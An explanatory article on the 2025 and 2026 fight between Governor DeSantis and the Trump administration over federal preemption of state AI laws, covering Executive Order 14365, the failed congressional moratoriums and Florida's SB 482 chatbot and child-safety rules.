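# Ron DeSantis and the Trump administration on federal preemption of state AI laws

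## How the dispute began and what the executive order does

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to act against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). A week earlier Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had proposed a set of such laws for his state, called the "AI Bill of Rights". DeSantis argued that a president cannot stop a state legislature by executive order, and he kept pressing for the bill. The two men disagree about how much regulation AI needs and about federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or enters a field Congress has reserved.

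### Statutes, executive orders and federal money

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes two kinds. In express preemption, Congress writes the override into the statute. In implied preemption, a court infers it. A court may do so when federal rules fill a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules, as with nuclear safety, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In all of these cases, judges look for the purpose of Congress. The Supreme Court has sometimes started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and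 welfare, but *Federal Preemption* notes that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. At the end of 2025, however, Congress had set no federal standard for AI, and there were few federal statutes or regulations that a state AI law could conflict with.

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the president's own officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that it has legal effect only if the president draws on a power in Article II of the Constitution, which establishes the presidency, or on a power Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it.

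Conditions on federal money leave a state's law in force, but the state loses funding if it keeps the law. Congress used this method to get states to adopt a drinking age of 21. It withheld a small share of highway funds from states that allowed younger people to drink, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) describes the limits on such conditions, including that the state must have clear notice of the terms, the condition must relate to the program's purpose, and the offer must not be coercive. The spending power belongs to Congress, so an agency may add its own condition only where Congress has authorized it.

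### Two failed attempts in Congress

The surest way to preempt state law is by statute, and Republicans in Congress tried to pass one twice in 2025. They first tried through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the center of Trump's agenda. The House of Representatives passed a version with a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the House exempted only laws of general application and laws meant to spread the use of AI. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones, which became one of DeSantis's main complaints.

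The Senate could not adopt the House text as written because the package was moving under a special budget procedure, and a Senate rule keeps out of such bills any provisions that mainly concern policy rather than the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42 billion federal fund for internet connections. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the Senate's parliamentarian accepted the new wording, but 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the plan. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who feared for state laws on children's online safety,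 negotiated a deal with Cruz for a five-year pause with some exemptions, but that deal also collapsed.

On 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour run of votes, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, adopting an amendment sponsored by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Cantwell objected, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, that states would have had to choose between enforcing consumer protections and accepting broadband money. The tally probably overstates the Senate's hostility to preemption. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. Cruz voted to remove his own provision but continued to support the idea afterwards.

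The second attempt came in the autumn. On 18 November, Trump called on social media for "one Federal Standard" in place of a "patchwork" of state AI rules. Republicans in Congress were already considering adding moratorium language to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. DeSantis called the idea "a subsidy to Big Tech" that month. On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption (Bloomberg, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Lawmakers released the text of the bill on 7 December without the moratorium language.

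The White House turned to an executive order after the defense bill failed, but it had drafted one while the bill was still under consideration. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) describes a six-page draft, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", that the administration circulated on 19 November. The draft proposed a litigation task force and funding restrictions, both of which remained in the final order.

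### December 2025

DeSantis moved first, announcing an AI Bill of Rights and a separate proposal on data centers at a press conference in The Villages, Florida, on 4 December (Florida Governor's Office, *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights*, 2025). The AI Bill of Rights is a list of consumer and child protections. At the same event, he criticized a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as an "overreach" that amounts to "putting every state in handcuffs" (Florida Phoenix, *'Age of darkness and deceit'*, 2025).

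Early on Monday 8 December, the day after the defense bill came out, Trump wrote on Truth Social that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI and that he would sign an order that week. He argued that no company could be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something. DeSantis replied on X within hours, "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action." He granted that Congress could in theory preempt the states by legislation, but doubted that it had the votes, and he called the ten-year ban "an AI amnesty". WUSF's *President Donald Trump eyes AI regulation amid Florida attention* includes both posts.

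The exchange took place on the first day of the Florida House's "Artificial Intelligence Week". Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican and the Speaker of the Florida House, had chosen the week of 8 to 12 December in a memo of 18 November, the same day Trump called for a single federal standard. House committees scheduled 14 hearings from Tuesday to Thursday, on subjects that included data centers and utility rates, emergency management, education, health and criminal justice. Perez took some of the governor's worries seriously, and had written in the memo that AI could harm emotionally vulnerable users. But the hearings were for discussion only, according to Florida Phoenix's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation*, and Perez's spokeswoman said that any talk of a larger regulatory framework belonged at the federal level. Three days before Trump issued the order, the leadership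 of the Florida House was therefore closer to him than to DeSantis on who should regulate AI. Ben Albritton, the Republican president of the state Senate, praised both men and wanted to see the order first.

Trump signed the executive order in the Oval Office on Thursday 11 December, with Cruz among those present. Its champion inside the White House was David Sacks, Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto, whom the press usually called the "AI czar". Bloomberg's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) attributes the signing to months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also names DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among the Republican governors at odds with the president over the order.

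### What the order directs

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order published in the Federal Register, opens with three complaints from Trump about state regulation: fifty different regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups; some states push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He names one law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and does not mention Florida. Section 2 makes it federal policy to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and officials are to measure state laws against that policy throughout the rest of the order.

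Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general, then Pam Bondi, 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy. Conflict with presidential policy alone does not invalidate a state law, so the task force needs another legal ground, and a court has to accept it. Trump suggested three: that the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the attorney general's judgment. The order does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state AI law, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

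Section 4 of the order gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws, in consultation with Sacks and other White House officials. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, along with laws to refer to the Task Force. The order did not define "onerous," but the list had to include at least laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Lutnick could also identify state laws that promote innovation.

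Section 5 of the order threatens some of the federal money that states receive. Within the same 90 days, the Commerce Department was to issue a notice making states with laws on its list ineligible for "non-deployment" BEAD funds, the part of the broadband program's money that is spent on purposes other than building networks. The Senate had rejected a similar funding condition in July. Under the order, an agency would impose it instead, and only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order is more tentative about other grants. Every agency must review its discretionary programs and determine whether it may make a grant depend on the state's not enacting a conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it for as long as the grant runs. Florida had passed no AI Bill of Rights in December 2025, so for its legislators the section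 was a warning about a law they might pass.

Trump also sought to use existing federal law to preempt state AI laws. Section 6 of the order directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 directs the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

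The order's 90-day deadlines fell on 11 March 2026. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by setting up the Task Force on 9 January. Commerce's delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90 days start only when the list of onerous laws is published.

Under section 8 of the order, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, were to draft a recommendation for a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. This is the only part of the order that seeks preemption by Congress, and the recommendation cannot take effect unless Congress acts.

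### Where the exemptions apply

The exemptions in section 8(b) of the order limit only what Sacks and Kratsios may recommend. Their draft statute may not preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The section also allows exemptions for "other topics."

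Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no such exemptions. If Florida passed a law to protect children from chatbots, Sacks and Kratsios could not ask Congress to override it. But the order would not prevent Bondi from suing over it, Lutnick from listing it as onerous, or an agency from withholding a grant because of it, as long as each action had a basis in existing law. Trump writes in the opening section that children should be protected, but there too he is describing the future national framework. The officials might well choose to leave child-safety laws alone, since it would be politically odd to attack them in court while promising to spare them in Congress, but the order does not require them to.

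DeSantis, by contrast, said at a roundtable in Jupiter, Florida, on 15 December that he was not worried about the order, because "it doesn't apply against the states directly", Orlando Weekly reported. That matches the order's text. He also argued, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*, that the White House was encouraging states to do much of what Florida had in mind. This goes further than the text, in which Trump promises not to seek preemption of certain laws but does not urge states to pass them.

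State senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed the proposal in the Florida Senate as SB 482 a week later, on 22 December.

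## The administration's case for a single national rule

Trump's case against state bills such as SB 482 begins with China. When he signed the December order, he said "We have to be unified" and "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025). In a post on 8 December, quoted in LexisNexis' *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025), he wrote that the United States was ahead of every other country but would not stay ahead for long if fifty states, "many of them bad actors", helped to write the rules.

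The administration argues that AI companies are in a close race, and that complying with state laws takes engineers and lawyers away from the product, while a Chinese competitor answers to one government. If this is right, even sensible state laws do damage because there are so many of them.

On the day of the signing, Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, wrote that he would have preferred an order that did not bar state laws, and that states "must help protect children and families while America accelerates its leadership in AI". Trump had also weakened his own argument by allowing the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its second-most advanced AI chips to China. Michael Sobolik, who studies competition with China at the Hudson Institute, told NPR that the sales could dilute America's most significant advantage in the race, depending on the quantity. A state's disclosure rule seems unlikely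 to threaten the American lead more than those sales would.

### What fifty sets of rules cost a developer

As evidence of a patchwork, the White House cites more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in its fact sheet on the order, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Companies don't have to comply with a bill until it becomes law, so the number overstates the burden. But 40 states enacted AI laws in 2025, according to LexisNexis. Many of these laws have little to do with how a company builds a model. Some ban fake nude images, and others require government agencies to disclose their use of AI.

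A company in Texas might train one large model and offer it in every state. California and New York require such developers to write protocols for preventing a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. The Associated Press explains in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) that Illinois lawmakers borrowed from both laws in 2026 and added a duty to hire an independent auditor, who checks whether the developer follows its own policies. Because the company offers the same model everywhere, the Illinois auditor would be examining safety work on a product that people in Texas use too.

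Different AI rules in three states are a real burden for a company, but it can obey all three by meeting the strictest rule. State laws truly conflict only when one forbids what another requires. Suppose the company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Colorado, on Trump's reading of its law, may require the company to adjust rankings that come out differently for protected groups. If a hypothetical law in a second state banned such adjustments, no single ranking would be legal in both places, and the company would have to build two versions or leave one of the states. The frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly add to one another's requirements, and they apply to developers of large, advanced models, which few start-ups build. Trump's claim that the patchwork hurts start-ups most is therefore weaker for these laws than for laws on ordinary business uses of AI.

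### One state setting policy for the rest

The Illinois audit also illustrates the complaint that a single large state can set policy for the whole country. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who supports preemption, has argued this for years. His *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* lists an article he wrote with Kevin Frazier titled "No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy". The complaint has some democratic force, since voters in Texas cannot vote out a legislator in Sacramento or Springfield. It is also not partisan, since Florida, the third most populous state, could have the same effect on companies as California.

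David Sacks argued that the federal government's authority over interstate commerce lets it override state AI laws. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, replied that states regulate interstate commerce all the time, and pointed to a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork even though they affected farmers elsewhere. Congress could use its commerce power to pass a preemption statute, but it had not done so. Some Republicans also objected to the principle of federal preemption. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman and a former ally of Trump, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI".

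### "Truthful outputs"

Trump's remaining complaint, in the order published in the Federal Register, is that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination may push models to produce "false results" so that outcomes do not differ for protected groups. This worry is serious if a model's accurate predictions differ between groups, because a duty to even them out would require making some of them less accurate.

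Whether a law makes a model's output false depends on why the model's predictions differ between groups. A hiring model trained on biased managers' decisions will rank some applicants too low, and correcting those rankings does not make them false.

The complaint also applies to few of the laws Republicans have written. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored Texas's AI law, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026) that he was not particularly worried about the White House's review. His law restricts specific uses, such as generating explicit sexual material involving children, and he thought it fell "well within the intent" of the White House's policy. Republican legislatures have mostly passed narrower laws like this one, while Democratic legislatures have gone further in regulating high-risk systems and automated decisions.

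### No federal standard to replace state law

Republicans most often objected that Washington had nothing to replace the state laws with. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* notes that both 2025 attempts at preemption lacked a meaningful federal standard. When the second one failed, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the language "a terrible provision" and said it should stay out of the defense bill. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who helped write bills against pornographic deepfakes of children, said her state could not wait for Congress to protect young people from online predators.

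Trump had signed a federal law in 2025 to curb nonconsensual AI deepfake imagery. At the signing of the December order, Sacks said, "Kid safety, we're going to protect", and promised that the administration would push back only on the most onerous state laws. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI, doubted the promise would help much. He expected the order to make states afraid to legislate even if courts overturned all of it.

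### Pressure on Republican-led states

A Utah bill tested Sacks's promise within two months. HB 286, introduced by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who report safety concerns. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reason. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), which first reported the letter, adds that White House officials had several conversations with Fiefia over two weeks but offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

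Utah's legislature ended its session on 6 March without passing any of its bills to regulate AI. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported HB 286, blamed the White House's "mid-session attack memo" for confusing legislators. She had an interest in the bill, but the timing fits her account. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he supported a federal standard, but "my job is to protect my constituents". He expected to be back the next year, perhaps with a stronger bill.

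In the first week of March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators "in Utah and other states" to drop AI bills. They argued that state efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles" and with Trump's own goals. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* quotes the letter and reports that Florida Speaker Perez said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

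The White House was more willing to bargain in Tennessee and Nebraska, where Republicans had modeled bills on the transparency laws of California and New York. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee on 7 April that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, and that it now covered "only chatbots". The Nebraska bill was narrowed in the same way, according to Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules*. A source familiar with the matter described these contacts as part of broader conversations about the president's priorities, while one Republican legislator complained of "unelected bureaucrats". This suggests that officials objected mainly to state duties on the companies that build frontier models, and could accept rules for chatbots. That would explain why they opposed HB 286 despite its child-protection plans.

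Elsewhere the order seems to have deterred almost no one. By June, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and the Illinois audit bill had passed almost unanimously. The Associated Press found no indication that the White House had sued a state or withheld money under the order. The Justice Department got involved in a Colorado case, but the Washington Legal Foundation points out that it relied on a private plaintiff, Elon Musk's company xAI, and would have a harder time with a case of its own. So the administration had its clearest successes with Republican legislators, who had the most to lose by displeasing the president.

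### The national framework and the proposals of June 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House released the national framework, the recommendation to Congress that the December order had called for. Sacks and Michael Kratsios wrote it, days before Sacks's 130-day term as special advisor ended. The four-page document contains 27 recommendations, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), and is not binding, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. Sacks and Kratsios mainly ask Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", in particular, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, those that regulate the development of AI. They also partly address the complaint about an empty federal standard by asking Congress to require age verification and privacy protections for AI services that children are likely to use, and to give parents tools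 to manage their children's use, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

Two different proposals followed in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft of about 260 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that this would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, developers would have federal duties, including incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the draft's provisions on outside verification to the Illinois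 audit. The Texas company in the example above would therefore still have safety duties, but only to the federal government.

Under the draft, states could still regulate the use of AI models and would keep their general privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws, so Florida could probably still have enacted rules for companion chatbots. The draft contains no child protections of its own. A spokesperson for Obernolte told The Daily Signal that those would come in separate legislation (*Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

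Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium a year earlier. According to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026), the deal would preempt some state AI laws in return for White House support for three measures she wanted, which were age verification, the NO FAKES Act on deepfakes, and the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). That version imposes a "duty of care", which requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from features such as endless scroll. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption". DeSantis called the plan an "amnesty for Big Tech".

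The scope of preemption was never settled. Blackburn said that it would extend only to matters related to the child-safety bills in the package, but child safety is the subject on which Republican states most want to legislate. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reports that Kratsios and other officials briefed advocacy groups on points that included overriding state laws on age verification, parental consent and minors' use of chatbots. A White House official said that the administration had no position on these points. Adopting them would have meant asking Congress to preempt the laws that section 8(b) of the December order required Kratsios to leave alone.

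Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told Mitchell that preemption should extend only as far as the federal protections that replace state law. The free-market James Madison Institute attacked the bargain, arguing that the administration would be giving up Americans' freedom to speak online in exchange for preemption.

The package stalled over the summer. The House had its own version of KOSA without the duty of care, and White House officials disagreed among themselves about how broad preemption should be, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz on 20 July but did not give the package a final endorsement, as Duball (2026) recounts in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. At that point, the two chambers had 33 shared working days left in the year.

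### Preemption in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute preempting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal preemption effort since the December order, was still arguing that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

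Trump's statements on AI that autumn were mixed. On 14 September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A light federal law would be compatible with all of these statements, but one strict enough that it might persuade Democrats to give up state laws probably would not.

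He will need Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. That would fall short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills, and of the two-thirds in each house (67 and 290) needed to override a Trump veto. Neither party can therefore pass an AI law without the other.

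Before the election, Republican leaders could bring up preemption without being sure they had the votes. From January, Democratic leaders decide what comes to the floor, and they have little reason to take up preemption without strong federal rules. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. Her draft with Obernolte shows that at least one Democrat would suspend some state laws as part of such a deal, but prominent members of both parties attacked the draft in June.

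## DeSantis's case for state rules, and what his bill would have done

DeSantis would accept preemption by Congress if a federal law with real safeguards replaced the state laws it removed. When the White House tried to revive preemption in June 2026, he wrote on X that preempting states "without enacting a sensible federal framework is just an amnesty for Big Tech". The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026) quotes the post. The word "sensible" leaves open which safeguards the federal law would need.

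"Amnesty" is too strong a word for what Congress had considered. The 2025 House moratorium exempted laws of general application, so a state could still have sued a company whose chatbot defrauded people. Florida has tested how far such laws reach without an AI Bill of Rights. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation into OpenAI's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University and filed a complaint against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A moratorium would have prevented Florida from writing new rules for harms that older laws handle badly.

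DeSantis also has a broader worry about AI. At the state Capitol on 6 March 2026, he said that people should not build technology that will "supplant us as human beings" and that "there needs to be a way to pull the plug", according to WFSU's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis is bolstering his push for AI rules* (2026). Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about the risks of AI, appeared with him. Tegmark said that a restaurant in Tallahassee can't sell a sandwich until an inspector has checked the kitchen. His wife and co-founder, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark, talked about chatbots that draw children into sexualized and violent conversations.

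SB 482 addresses her concern much more than his. It doesn't require products to be inspected before they go on sale or give anyone the power to switch a system off.

### Companion chatbots and children

The Florida Senate passed *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* on 4 March 2026. Its longest set of new duties concerns companion chatbots. MultiState's *Inside Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"* traces these rules to the suicide of a Florida teenager who had role-played with a customized chatbot.

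The bill defines a companion chatbot as one that remembers earlier conversations to personalize new ones, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up an ongoing personal dialogue. The definition excludes customer service bots, simple voice assistants, school tools, and bots that stick to the subject of a video game or theme park. It is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant with memory qualifies, but it might if it tends to ask users how they are feeling.

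DeSantis's bill would have barred companion chatbot platforms from giving a minor an account without a parent's consent. A consenting parent could have read every conversation, limited the hours and days of use, cut off contact with other account holders, and received a timely alert if the child expressed a wish to hurt themselves or someone else. The platform would have had to remind the child at the start, and at least every hour after that, that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. It would also have needed "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing sexual or other material that Florida law treats as harmful to minors. If a parent asked to close the account, the platform would have had ten business days to do so and would have had to delete the child's personal information.

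The attorney general's office could seek up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation, plus punitive damages for a consistent pattern of them. The child could separately sue within a year of discovering the violation and recover up to $10,000 in damages. Before suing, the attorney general could choose to give the platform 45 days to fix the problem, and could not sue if the platform fixed it to the office's satisfaction. A platform that knowingly ignored a user's age could not be given this time.

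### Rules for other businesses, agencies and schools

The other rules cover much more than companion chatbots. Anyone who offers a bot to people in Florida would have to tell them at the start of a conversation, and at least hourly afterward, that they are not talking to a human. The only exception is for bots that employees use inside a business. The attorney general could seek the same $50,000 under this rule without having to show that the operator acted knowingly or recklessly.

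Under SB 482, "artificial intelligence technology companies" could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless they first removed anything linking it to a person. MultiState notes that Florida's existing privacy law mostly covers companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. SB 482 has no such threshold, and its definition of an AI technology company includes any business that "implements" AI. The bill allows disclosures that federal law specifically authorizes, but makes no exception for disclosures the customer has agreed to. Read literally, it could stop a furniture shop that uses AI to recommend sofas from giving a customer's address to a delivery firm. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue over that, but the shop would have to rely on the attorney general's discretion.

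The bill would bar businesses from using an AI-generated image of a person commercially without that person's consent. The person could sue for an injunction, lost royalties and punitive damages.

The bill would have barred state and local agencies from buying AI products from companies based in, or owned or controlled by, a "foreign country of concern" such as China or Russia. Bidders would have had to sign a sworn statement that they were not such a company.

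The bill would have barred public and private schools from giving students AI teaching tools before sixth grade, except under staff supervision, for translation, or to help a child with a disability. Parents of older students would have received notice and could have opted out.

SB 482 is narrower than what DeSantis announced in December 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights* lists a ban on AI systems offering "licensed" therapy and limits on how insurers use AI to deny claims, neither of which is in the bill. DeSantis's data center proposals went into a separate bill, SB 484. Tom Leek, the sponsor of SB 482, called it a consumer protection measure and "not the universe of things that could be done".

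### Which rights a resident could enforce

SB 482 opens with a list of twelve "rights", but residents may exercise them only "in accordance with existing law", and the list creates no "new or independent rights". A Floridian could not sue over the list itself and could enforce a right only to the extent that other law protects it.

Some of the rights are backed by rules elsewhere in the bill. The right to know whether one is talking to a machine is backed by the bot notice, and the right to control a child's use of AI by the chatbot and school rules. That second right is much narrower than it sounds, since parents would gain no new control over a chatbot that does not count as a companion. The right against commercial use of one's likeness is the strongest for an adult because the person affected can sue, while only the attorney general can enforce the notice and data rules.

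Other rights restate protections Floridians already have, such as those against fraud, stalking, defamation and sexual deepfakes. The bill gives residents little means of exercising a few of the rights. Residents would have a right to know whether AI companies are collecting their biometric data, but the bill does not require companies to tell them. They would also have a right to stop a companion chatbot from posing as a copyrighted character, though in practice that remains a matter for the copyright owner under federal law.

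### Vague terms, cost and free speech

The tech trade group CCIA (2026) wrote to senators on 9 January to oppose the bill as "expansive and fragmented". Tom Mann, its state policy manager, argued that SB 482 would raise compliance costs "without delivering clear safety benefits", and that companies find it harder to launch features in a state with its own rules. CBS News' *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" amid tech group's opposition* reports Leek's answer that if neither Florida nor Congress acted, "those protections won't exist" for children and vulnerable adults. Mann's cost argument is hard to dismiss for the hourly notices, which a company would have to build for Florida whether or not anyone was confused. It is weaker for parental controls, whose safety benefit is easier to see.

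Critics also attacked the bill's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) warned that even weather apps could fall under the bill. Most of the child-safety rules would not apply to a weather app, because it is not a companion chatbot, but the data rule probably would, because the app's maker "implements" AI. Carlos Guillermo Smith, a Democratic senator from Orlando who thought parts of the bill were a move in the right direction, also wanted clearer definitions. Leek said in January that he expected some parts to be "tightened", but the broad definition was still in the bill when the Senate voted.

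Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, thought much of the bill unnecessary. Loesel (2026), in *Set the Floor, Not the Ceiling*, points out that Florida's likeness law dates from 1967 and applies to an AI-generated image just as it does to a photograph. SB 482's new paragraph on AI-generated likenesses repeats the existing one almost word for word, which supports his point. However, his examples do not include a law that lets parents see or limit what a child does on a companion chatbot, the part of the bill its supporters cared about most.

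The constitutional objections are more serious. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance argued that parental consent would force users to prove their age with official identification or a face scan. SB 482 does not require either, and it punishes only knowing or reckless violations by chatbot platforms. But a court might consider a platform reckless if it simply trusted the birth date a child typed in, so many platforms would probably check users' ages. In *Mind the Gap*, Martinez expects the consent rule to require age verification in practice and asks whether the bill compels speech.

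According to MultiState, a federal judge has for now blocked a similar Colorado law that made social media platforms show minors a pop-up warning every 30 minutes. The judge found that the law likely violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. Courts may be more tolerant of Florida's message because it would state a fact, that the user is talking to a machine. Repeating it every hour to an adult who already knows this is harder to justify. CCIA and another trade group, NetChoice, were already challenging two Florida internet laws in federal court, so SB 482 might well have drawn a First Amendment suit even if Trump had never signed the order.

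### What the president can do alone

DeSantis is legally correct that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt" state legislation, and the legal research group LawAI agrees. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* adds that federal agencies are also unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption, and advises businesses to keep complying with state laws.

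But Trump can still send lawyers to court and tell agencies to attach conditions to grants, and either could hurt a state even if its law remains valid.

In court, the Justice Department would have to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law or regulation. One ground suggested in the order is interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts read this as also forbidding states to discriminate against businesses from other states, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. DeSantis said in December that he did not expect such a suit against Florida, and that the state would be "well positioned to prevail", Fox Business reported. He was probably right about Florida's position, because SB 482 would put the same duties on a chatbot company in Miami as on one in San Francisco, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision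 on California's pork rules makes it difficult to win just by showing that a law affects businesses elsewhere.

### The Colorado case

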